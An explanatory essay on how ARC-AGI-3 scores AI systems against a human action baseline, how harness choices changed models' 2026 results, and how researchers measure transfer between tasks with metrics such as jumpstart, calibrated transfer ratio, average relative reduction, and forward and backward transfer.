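For each level $l$ that an AI system completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline $h_l$ by the number of actions the system took, $a_l$, and squares the result. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

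$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

A level the system does not complete scores zero. The final result is the average of $E$ over all games. ARC Prize calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency.

An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking and using software tools do not count. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. The score is the square of the baseline divided by the system's number of actions, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

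Consider an invented game with five levels, each of which takes people 10 actions. An AI system completes four of them.

| Level | Weight | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the system scores 16.7%. Someone who sees only that number might think the system can hardly play. A second system that completes the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck would score 3/15, or 20%, and rank above the first.

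Two caps limit how much a system can gain by playing better than people. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 in the example. The other cap applies to single levels, but ARC Prize describes it inconsistently. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio $h_l/a_l$ at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132.25%, but the text next to it gives a range of 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also gives a maximum of 115% for a level, so the equation is probably wrong.

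The difference matters when a system needs far fewer actions than people on some levels and more on others. If it needs far fewer on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take up to 20% more actions than people on the fifth and still get 100% for the game when the score is capped at 1.15. With the printed equation, it could take up to 68% more.

ARC Prize also stops a system that uses more than five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This barely changes the score for that level, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway, and the Foundation therefore considers the effect negligible. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to play levels 3 to 5. A system that matched people on level 1, needed 60 actions instead of 10 to understand level 2, and matched people again from there on would score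 87% without the limit and 6.7% with it. The rule therefore heavily penalises systems that learn late and suddenly, and the score does not distinguish them from systems that would never have learned.

The scoring rule has also changed since the launch. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best human player, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize found that this gave luck too much influence. In at least one level, players had to choose between options before they could know which one led to the shortest solution. According to ARC Prize, the change raised the scores of humans and AI systems by about half a percentage point.

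### Who the human baseline represents

ARC Prize ranks only the people who complete a level, so those who get stuck don't affect its baseline. In the game ft09, only four of the ten testers completed the last level, so its baseline is the third-best result among those four. A system that scores 100% is about as efficient as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is far better than a typical player does.

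OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48%. This is plausible because more than half of the attempts at the public games ended before the last level, and a tester who stops early gets nothing for the remaining levels. A score of 48% on the public games is therefore roughly average for a human, and a reader who takes 100% as the human average will greatly underrate AI systems.

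Forum user momom2 goes further in *momom2's shortform* and calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% close to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The objection to the baseline is fair, because the 100% describes what at least two people in a group could do, while the AI score describes one system's efficiency. But if OpenAI's estimate is right, the rule does not guarantee high scores for humans either, and a gap between 48% and less than 1% would still have been very large.

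The testers also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they solved in a limited time, so it made sense to try things quickly instead of thinking for long about each move. They would probably have used fewer moves if each one had cost them money. OpenAI points out that the models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them, so the conditions were equal in that respect, but the models were under no time pressure.

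### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, the best result of four leading models. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also said there that it had reworded the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from move to move. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so even the early scores are not strictly comparable.

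Scores rose quickly in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2% on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two changes to the harness had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The harness now kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older parts of long sessions instead of deleting them.

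The next big step was GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the methods that a model's developer has built for long sessions, including the two that OpenAI had recommended.

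By November, several models scored near the maximum in one harness and well below it in the other. The table combines GPT-6 Astra's two scores with figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
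| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list does not specify which harness was used for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%. It was probably the Provider Adapter, since the listed scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their scores with that harness.

Which model ranks first depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about two points in the other.

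ARC Prize also holds a yearly competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, in results released on 4 December, and that nobody won the track's $700,000 grand prize. These systems are purpose-built, so their scores are weaker evidence of general learning ability than the scores of models that nobody had prepared for the games.

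*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the competition's top entries, an agent that learns during a game by testing guesses about the rules with short series of moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which it can still read after its earlier input is gone. The model's weights are not trained on the test games, so the agent learns within a game only through its input and files. Using an open model on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in nine hours.

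### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize had good reasons for starting with a minimal harness. It wanted to measure a model's general ability, and an engineer can build a lot of human knowledge about the games into the software around the model. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It also argued that a general system should not need special help with each new task, just as the human testers had no briefing or tools. Using the same interface for all models also makes them easier to compare.

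The Foundation supported this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its example only half supports this, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness still greatly improved the score on tr87.

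OpenAI objected that the official harness prevented its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from learning. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the session exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit allows only about 42 frames. In a later level that takes people 50 moves, the model would no longer be able to see its first moves by the time it finished.

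OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them this way in its products. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old context roughly tripled the score and cut the model's output to a sixth. In OpenAI's view, a test without these features measures a configuration that its customers don't use.

Chollet accepted much of this. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they were available to all users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now reports results from each harness separately under its testing policy.

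For a comparison with people, OpenAI has the better argument. Human testers could remember why they had made their last move, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no tester had. The same standard also rules out help that the testers lacked. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. Because the testers had no such tools, ARC Prize warned that the result describes the model together with its tools.

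Neither harness is neutral for comparing models. The Provider Adapter gives each model different software, so part of a model's lead may come from its developer's software rather than the model itself. The Standard harness treats all models alike, but this puts models whose training relied on retained reasoning at a greater disadvantage. Fine-tuning every model with the same settings also disadvantages some models more than others.

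The size of the effect is clear from ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
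| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

The model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference only where the harness discarded the reasoning. ARC Prize reports single runs, so small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance, and the unexpected dip at low effort in the Standard harness might be too.

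Some news coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the newer model were 13 times better, but the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison. With the same kind of harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the harness cannot account for all of the progress. But nobody knows how much better the March models would have done if they could have remembered their reasoning, so their scores below 1% are weak evidence of how badly they learned.

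Comparing results from the public and semi-private games carries a similar risk, because ARC Prize's documents contradict each other about which set is harder. According to the paper, the public games are easier for both humans and AI, but according to the testing policy, they are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the semi-private games therefore can't safely be compared directly with the average tester's 48% on the public games.

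### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

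The model's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One note amounts to a three-step plan to lengthen one mechanism, shorten another, then shorten the first again. In PRO-LONG it also wrote software for each game. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

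Models now use about half as many actions as people, so the score has a ceiling effect. A system that needs 10% fewer actions than the baseline gets nearly the same credit for a level as one that needs 80% fewer. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is therefore almost no evidence of which learns faster. Raw action counts would be more informative because they have no cap.

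### What an action count leaves out

Action counts include both the moves a player makes to learn how a game works and the moves it makes to carry out a solution. The games are deterministic, so a player who knows the rules can try out hundreds of sequences in its head or in a program, without adding to the count, and then make only the moves that work. A low action count can therefore come from quick learning, thorough planning or both.

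ARC Prize's data can partly separate the actions spent learning a game from those needed to complete it. Besides the human baseline, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game, and attributes the gap between that number and the best first attempts to exploration and learning. Suppose a level takes at least 8 actions, people need 20 and an AI system needs 10. By the official measure, the system is twice as efficient. But people took 12 more actions than necessary and the system only 2, so by this measure it needed a sixth of the exploration. If the minimum were 2 actions, people would have taken 18 extra actions and the system 8, a ratio of 2.25 instead of 6. Poor planning also adds unnecessary actions, so the number of extra actions is an upper estimate of how many went into learning.

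The score also leaves out computation, although ARC Prize publishes the cost next to it. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. A human tester's basic pay works out at about $13 per attempt. With the $5 bonus and the 42% success rate on the public games, each game a person solved cost about $35, a tenth of the model's cost. More reasoning generally reduced the model's cost. In both harnesses, the run without reasoning was the most expensive, probably because a model that doesn't plan ahead makes more moves, and each move costs money.

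The cost comparison is rough, since the model's price includes the provider's profit and the testers' pay has to be enough to get them to turn up. ARC Prize also worked out the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, about 0.6 cents for a whole session, but this counts only the energy the brain uses during the test. The model's cost is based on OpenAI's prices, and Frieder's result on one graphics card suggests that a fairly high score does not have to cost thousands of dollars.

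### What counts as earlier experience

The count of actions starts when a game starts, so it leaves out everything the player learned beforehand. AI systems and people begin with very different amounts of experience. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. The model 801-30B-A3B, which is small by the standards of late 2026, went through 11.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, or more than 150,000 for every word the child has heard. If the child and the model each learned an unfamiliar game in 20 moves, they would be equally efficient from the first move onwards, even though the model had far more experience before the game began.

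Words may not be the right thing to count, though. The games contain no language, and a ten-year-old has also spent more than 50,000 waking hours looking at objects, moving them and playing with other people. Evolution shaped her brain for such tasks, and she may have played a lot of video games. A language model has never handled an object, but its training text may include many thousands of descriptions of games, as well as code for solving mazes. There is no agreed way to convert one of these kinds of experience into another, so any single ratio between a person's experience and a model's depends on what the evaluator decides to count.

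ARC Prize avoids the problem by designing games to require only ideas that every player already has and to resemble nothing that any player has practised, so additional knowledge should not help. This works only as long as the games are new to the model. The public games have been available since March 2026, ARC Prize has published 342 recordings of people playing them, and a developer could generate any number of similar games for training. ARC Prize says it tries to exclude systems specially prepared in this way, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. The human testers had no chance to prepare, because nobody had told them what the test was.

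Relative Human Action Efficiency also differs from Chollet's definition in how it treats relevant knowledge from pretraining. His formula counts this knowledge against a system, while the score leaves it out, and Goldfeder and colleagues would leave it out too.

Whether to count a model's pretraining as part of its learning depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know how soon a system will cope with an unfamiliar program has no reason to penalize it for its pretraining, just as she would not penalize a job applicant for having gone to university. For her, the adapter results are good evidence that the best models can learn small rule-based tasks with less trial and error than most people. A scientist who wants to know whether the models' training is as efficient as human learning would have to include the pretraining, and cannot get the answer from ARC-AGI-3.

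### A full score and general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published the human data in the spring, it presented the gap between people and AI systems on these games as proof that AGI did not exist yet. Several models have since nearly closed the gap. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI.

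The position is consistent because if a system has to learn everything people can learn, failing to learn one kind of task that people learn rules it out, but succeeding at that kind doesn't show that it can learn the others. However, the argument from failure depends on a sound test, and the harness had made some of the failures look worse than they were.

ARC Prize's main reason for caution is that the games are narrow. They all have the same format and few controls, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end that the designers chose. A new employee, by contrast, often has to decide which goal is worth pursuing, using partly wrong information and working with colleagues whose reactions change from day to day. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system could learn that job as efficiently as a person. The games are also short, at about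 20 minutes for a human player, so they do not show whether a system can keep learning for months.

According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

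## Setting up a transfer experiment and scoring it

A score on ARC-AGI-3 describes how efficiently a system learns new games, but not whether practice at an earlier game made any difference. To find that out, an evaluator has to vary what the system has practised and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose a source task and a target task.
2. Train one copy of the system on the source task and then on the target task, testing it at regular intervals during the target training.
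3. Train an identical copy on the target task alone, with the same examples, settings search and tests. This is the control condition.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.
5. Compare the two sets of learning curves on the target task.

If the model is pretrained, both copies start from the pretrained weights, so the experiment measures only what the source training adds. If an agent's weights stay fixed, its experience from the source task is in its session and files, so the control is the same model in the same harness with a new session and an empty workspace.

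Calling a source task and a target task "similar" is too vague, because tasks can differ in many ways. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A second HalfCheetah task might differ from the first in the area the runner can move in, the force of its joints, what earns reward or the laws of physics. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) builds its target tasks from its source tasks. An agent first learns simple household tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempts tasks that combine more steps, such as tidying a room.

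A quick trial can narrow the choice of source tasks if it isn't clear which will help. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one solved task as an example and recorded how much its score on another task changed. They did this for ordered pairs of tasks, since A can help with B even if B doesn't help with A.

### Which control to use

The choice of control determines what a positive result means.

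| Practice before the target task | What it means if the transfer copy does better |
|---|---|
| None | The source training helped |
| Extra target practice, as much as the source training | The source training was a better use of the time than more target practice |
| An unrelated source task | The content of the source task mattered, not just having trained on something |

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) distinguishes between counting only the time spent on the target task and also counting the time spent on the source task. Suppose the control needs 1,000 attempts to master a target task, and the transfer copy needs 400 after 500 attempts at the source task. The transfer copy saves 60% of the target practice but only 10% of the total. With 700 attempts at the source task, the transfer copy would have needed 1,100 in total, 100 more than the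 control.

Someone designing a course of training should count the time spent on both the source and target tasks, because the source training takes time too. To judge how well a system can reuse what it has learned, it makes more sense to count only the target practice, just as an employer can ignore a model's pretraining. Taylor and Stone found that most researchers ignored the source time even when a person had picked the source task specifically to speed up learning.

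Training on an unrelated source task is a separate check, which tests whether the benefit comes from general familiarity with the setup. If ten hours on a motorbike helped someone drive a lorry as much as ten hours in a van, the benefit would probably come from knowing the road signs. Similarly, an AI system can learn the answer format or how to use its tools from almost any task in the same harness.

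Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, used this second control with agents that build forecasting models. Before each task, an agent received notes that agents had written on earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or nothing. With relevant notes rather than unrelated ones, three of the four agents produced first solutions that were 2.6 to 5.9 points better, but they did worse on a measure of how early they found good solutions. For two agents, both kinds of notes led to similar final gains over no notes. Without the unrelated notes, the evaluator might have credited those gains to relevant experience.

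### Head start, final advantage and time to threshold

Taylor and Stone describe several ways to compare the curves. The head start (they call it "jumpstart") is the difference in score before any target training. The final advantage is the difference once both curves have levelled off. Time to threshold is the amount of practice each copy needs to reach a chosen score. Consider an invented example with six tests:

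| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 350 |
| Transfer | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 440 |

The transfer copy has a head start of 30 points and a final advantage of zero. It reaches 70 on the second test, while the control reaches it on the fourth.

Each of these measures leaves out most of the learning curve. A head start doesn't show whether the copy learns any faster afterwards. A final advantage can't be measured until both copies have finished learning, which may take too long, and it may be hard to tell when they have finished. Time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend reporting several measures.

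The measures can also give different results in practice. In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its session and files throughout the series, and the other started afresh on each problem. The table shows the lead of the version that kept its experience, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column averages the score of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes, counting the time before the first valid solution as zero.

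| Agent | First solution | Average over the session | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |

Kimi K3 has the largest average lead but almost no lead at the end. Most of its average lead comes from submitting its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier. When Qin and colleagues started each curve at the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, the lead became negative for every agent. Experience helped the agents get started, but there was no sign that it helped them improve a solution.

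Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol only, and its lead in the middle column varied by up to 7.14 points. That is more than the average lead of either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4, although they call the variation small, so only the two large leads in that column look reliable.

### Four measures of the whole curve

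Gorski and Laird (2009), in *Evaluating Evaluations*, compare four measures that use the whole curve. Let $A_T$ be the sum of the transfer copy's scores over $n$ tests and $A_C$ the control's sum. (Gorski and Laird write integrals, but in practice they also add up separate tests.)

The **transfer ratio** divides one sum by the other:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{A_T}{A_C}$$

In the example, the ratio is 440/350, or 1.26. A value of 1 means no transfer. Taylor and Stone subtract the control's sum before dividing, so their ratio for the same curves is 0.26. The ratio needs positive scores, so if some are negative, the evaluator has to add a constant to all of them. This changes the ratio because it increases both sums but not the difference between them.

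**Transfer regret** divides the difference by the area of a box around the curves, from the worst observed score to the best:

$$\text{transfer regret} = \frac{A_T - A_C}{n\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min})}$$

Here it is 90/(6 × 60), or 0.25. Higher is better, despite the name. Regret can be calculated without outside information, but it doesn't account for how much room the control left for improvement. If scores range from 0 to 1, raising the average from 0.2 to 0.5 counts the same as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, although the first removes 38% of the shortfall from a perfect score and the second removes 75%.

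The **calibrated transfer ratio** (CTR) measures the share of the shortfall that transfer removes:

$$\text{CTR} = 1 - \frac{n\,p_{\text{opt}} - A_T}{n\,p_{\text{opt}} - A_C}$$

The evaluator must know $p_{\text{opt}}$, the best possible score. If it is 100, the control falls short by 250 points in total and the transfer copy by 160, so the CTR is 0.36. If it is 80, the CTR is 0.69. When the optimum is unknown, Gorski and Laird suggest using an expert's score or a theoretical limit.

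The CTR is undefined when the control is perfect and unstable when it is nearly perfect. It can also weight equal gains and losses differently. Cutting a shortfall from 30 points to 10 gives 0.67, but raising it from 10 to 30 gives −2, so a system with these results on two tasks would average about −0.67 even though it gained as many points as it lost.

**Average relative reduction** (ARR) measures how much less practice the transfer copy needs to reach each score:

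$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{p_T^{*} - p_C^{0}} \int_{p_C^{0}}^{p_T^{*}} \left(1 - \frac{x_T(p)}{x_C(p)}\right) dp$$

$x_T(p)$ and $x_C(p)$ are the tests on which the transfer copy and the control first reach score $p$. The average runs from the control's first score, $p_C^0$, to the transfer copy's final level, $p_T^*$. In the example, the transfer copy reaches scores between 60 and 70 on test 2 instead of test 4, a reduction of 50%. The average over all scores from 20 to 80 is 48%. (Gorski and Laird's text at one point has the sign reversed, but in their formula a positive value means that transfer helped.)

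ARR doesn't need a threshold or a known optimum, but it has other weaknesses. Scores that the control never reaches count as a 100% reduction, so ARR equals 1 whenever the transfer copy is always above the control's best, whether by one point or fifty. The average stops at the transfer copy's final level, so ARR doesn't reflect a lower final score. A copy that quickly reaches 60 and stays there can have a high ARR even if the control goes on to reach 90. In short experiments, the numbering of the tests also affects ARR. If the first test in the example is numbered 0 because no practice has taken place yet, ARR rises from 0.48 to 0.78.

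The next table shows how robust the measures are to two changes unrelated to transfer. One adds 100 points to every score, including the optimum. The other continues the experiment for six more tests, with both copies still scoring 80 on each.

| Measure | Original | 100 points added | Six more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Transfer regret | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
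| CTR, optimum 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| CTR, optimum 80 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ARR | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Measuring for longer reduces the CTR only if the copies level off below the optimum, because each extra test then adds to both copies' shortfalls.

### The grid-world experiment

Gorski and Laird tried the four measures on a very simple learner. It starts in the top left corner of a 4 by 4 grid and must find a goal cell next to the bottom right corner. Each move loses the learner 1 point, and an action in the goal cell earns 6 points and ends the attempt. The goal is five moves away, so a perfect attempt earns 1 point. The learner keeps a table of the expected future reward of every move in every cell and updates it as it goes.

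The control started with a table of zeros, while the transfer copy had first learned the same grid with the goal in the corner itself. Gorski and Laird then repeated the experiment on a 3 by 3 grid, where the goal was worth 4 points and a perfect attempt again earned 1 point. They averaged each curve over 20,000 runs.

| Grid | Transfer ratio | Transfer regret | CTR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 1.2172 | 0.1739 | 0.8278 | 0.6339 |
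| 3 by 3 | 1.4205 | 0.2739 | 0.7856 | 0.6236 |

Transfer was greater in the small grid when measured by the transfer ratio and transfer regret, but slightly greater in the large grid when measured by the CTR and ARR.

Transfer regret is higher for the small grid, even though transfer closed a smaller part of the gap, because the control did worse there. Dividing transfer regret by the CTR gives the control's average shortfall as a share of the range between the worst and best scores. This was 21% in the large grid and 35% in the small one. Transfer removed 83% of the shortfall in the large grid, for a transfer regret of 17% of the range. In the small grid it removed 79%, for a transfer regret of 27%.

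The transfer ratio has the same problem, and it also depends on the constant added to the scores, since most scores in these grids are negative. Gorski and Laird don't report the constant, but their ratios are consistent with one that raises the worst score to zero. The match is exact for the small grid and close for the large one. A larger constant would have brought both ratios closer to 1.

Gorski and Laird expected less transfer in the small grid, because moving the goal by one cell is a bigger change there. The CTR and ARR match this expectation, but this is weak support for the two metrics, because nobody had measured the true amount of transfer independently. The difference in ARR is also only about one percentage point.

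They recommend the CTR when the optimum is known and the ARR when it isn't, and advise against transfer regret and the transfer ratio. They say that the CTR and ARR meet more of their ten criteria for a good measure. In their table, however, the CTR, ARR and transfer regret each meet seven, and the transfer ratio meets five. The case against transfer regret therefore depends on which criteria it fails. It doesn't compare the result with any outside standard, and it can't distinguish a copy that removes most of a small shortfall from one that removes little of a large one. Those are good reasons to avoid it when comparing transfer across tasks.

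Taylor and Stone doubted that any of the measures they discussed allowed fair comparisons between different kinds of task. The CTR and ARR put results on a common scale, but that alone doesn't make comparisons fair. A CTR of 0.8 between nearly identical grids may be less impressive than one of 0.2 between tasks that share little.

### Forward and backward transfer

Systems in use usually meet a long sequence of tasks, and each one can affect both later and earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the system on every task after it finishes training on each one. The results form an accuracy matrix, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. An invented example with three tasks looks like this:

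| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After task 1 | 80 | 25 | 10 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 85 | 30 |
| After task 3 | 65 | 70 | 90 |

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a task the system hasn't trained on yet. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on a task it has already learned. For $T$ tasks, with $b_i$ as the accuracy on task $i$ before any training,

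$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\big), \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big)$$

In the example, the system's accuracy on task 2 just before training on it is 15 points higher than at the start. For task 3 the difference is 20 points, so forward transfer is the average, 17.5. Final accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 is 15 points lower than it was right after training on each, so backward transfer is −15, which means the system has forgotten part of what it learned.

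This forward transfer measures only the head start on a new task, so it can miss a large improvement in learning. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, each task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. One method trained a separate small network for each task on 1,000 examples, starting from a copy of the previous task's network. Its forward transfer was zero, yet accuracy after training rose from 18% on the first task to 56% on the seventeenth. The tasks should be about equally hard, so the earlier training evidently helped the networks learn faster. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that more frequent testing would produce a full learning curve for each task, which would reveal such an effect.

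Other researchers use the same names for different quantities. *FreeMOCA* (2026) defines forward transfer as the average accuracy on all tasks not yet trained, without subtracting a baseline. That gives 21.7 in the example, where an untrained system would get 10. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) similarly defines backward transfer as the average accuracy on earlier tasks, which gives 65 instead of −15. A reader who took 65 for a change in accuracy would think the system had improved greatly on the earlier tasks, when it had forgotten part of them.

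### How evaluators apply this to language-model agents

Many recent agents keep their weights fixed and learn by changing their notes or instructions. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an accuracy matrix for such agents, with the original harness as the baseline. In one experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash worked through 50 requests with missing details, where it should ask the user a question, and then 50 complete requests, where it should act immediately. A method called GEPA rewrote part of its instructions as it worked. The table shows the change in accuracy from the start, in percentage points.

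| | Requests with missing details | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| After practice with missing details | +15.5 | +1.3 |
| After practice with complete requests | +2.5 | +6.5 |

The later practice removed 13 of the 15.5 points. At first, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of the relevant cases. One round of practice raised this to 29.8%, but the next reduced it to 11.2% because GEPA rewrote the instructions to favour acting at once.

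Experience can also harm performance on tasks the agent hasn't practised yet. In a longer sequence, two rounds of database work lowered the agent's accuracy on requests with missing details by 6.8 points before it had practised any such requests. Its new instructions were to explore the database, so it looked things up when it should have asked the user.

Chen and colleagues calculate harm from declines alone, counting any rise as zero. Random rises therefore can't cancel random falls, so even a harness that never changed would appear to do slight harm. Yang and colleagues similarly separate rises from falls, so an agent can show both backward transfer and forgetting on the same task.

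Their benchmark repeats one test task throughout a sequence of about 100 other tasks. The agent first takes the test with no experience, then again after five helpful tasks, and then at intervals during a mostly helpful or mostly harmful sequence. Forward transfer compares the later tests with the first one, while backward transfer and forgetting compare them with the second. On programming tasks, an agent that looks up similar past cases had a forward transfer of +5.1 points in mostly harmful sequences, even though those sequences lowered its score. Its average rise above the second test was 3.1 points and its average fall below it was 18.1, a net loss of about 15. The five helpful tasks must therefore have raised its score by about 20 points before the harmful sequence removed most of that gain.

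The order of the tasks can affect which agent looks best. On an older benchmark, Yang and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two orders, and the ranking changed.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, average over five runs, which may use different orders. In one of their tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more the fewer exploratory queries it makes. They compare an agent that remembers the earlier questions with the same agent starting afresh on each one, and calculate

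$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible. This is the same quantity as the CTR, since subtracting the memory agent's share of the shortfall from 1 gives the same fraction. The best agent in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, gained 25.4% of what was possible.

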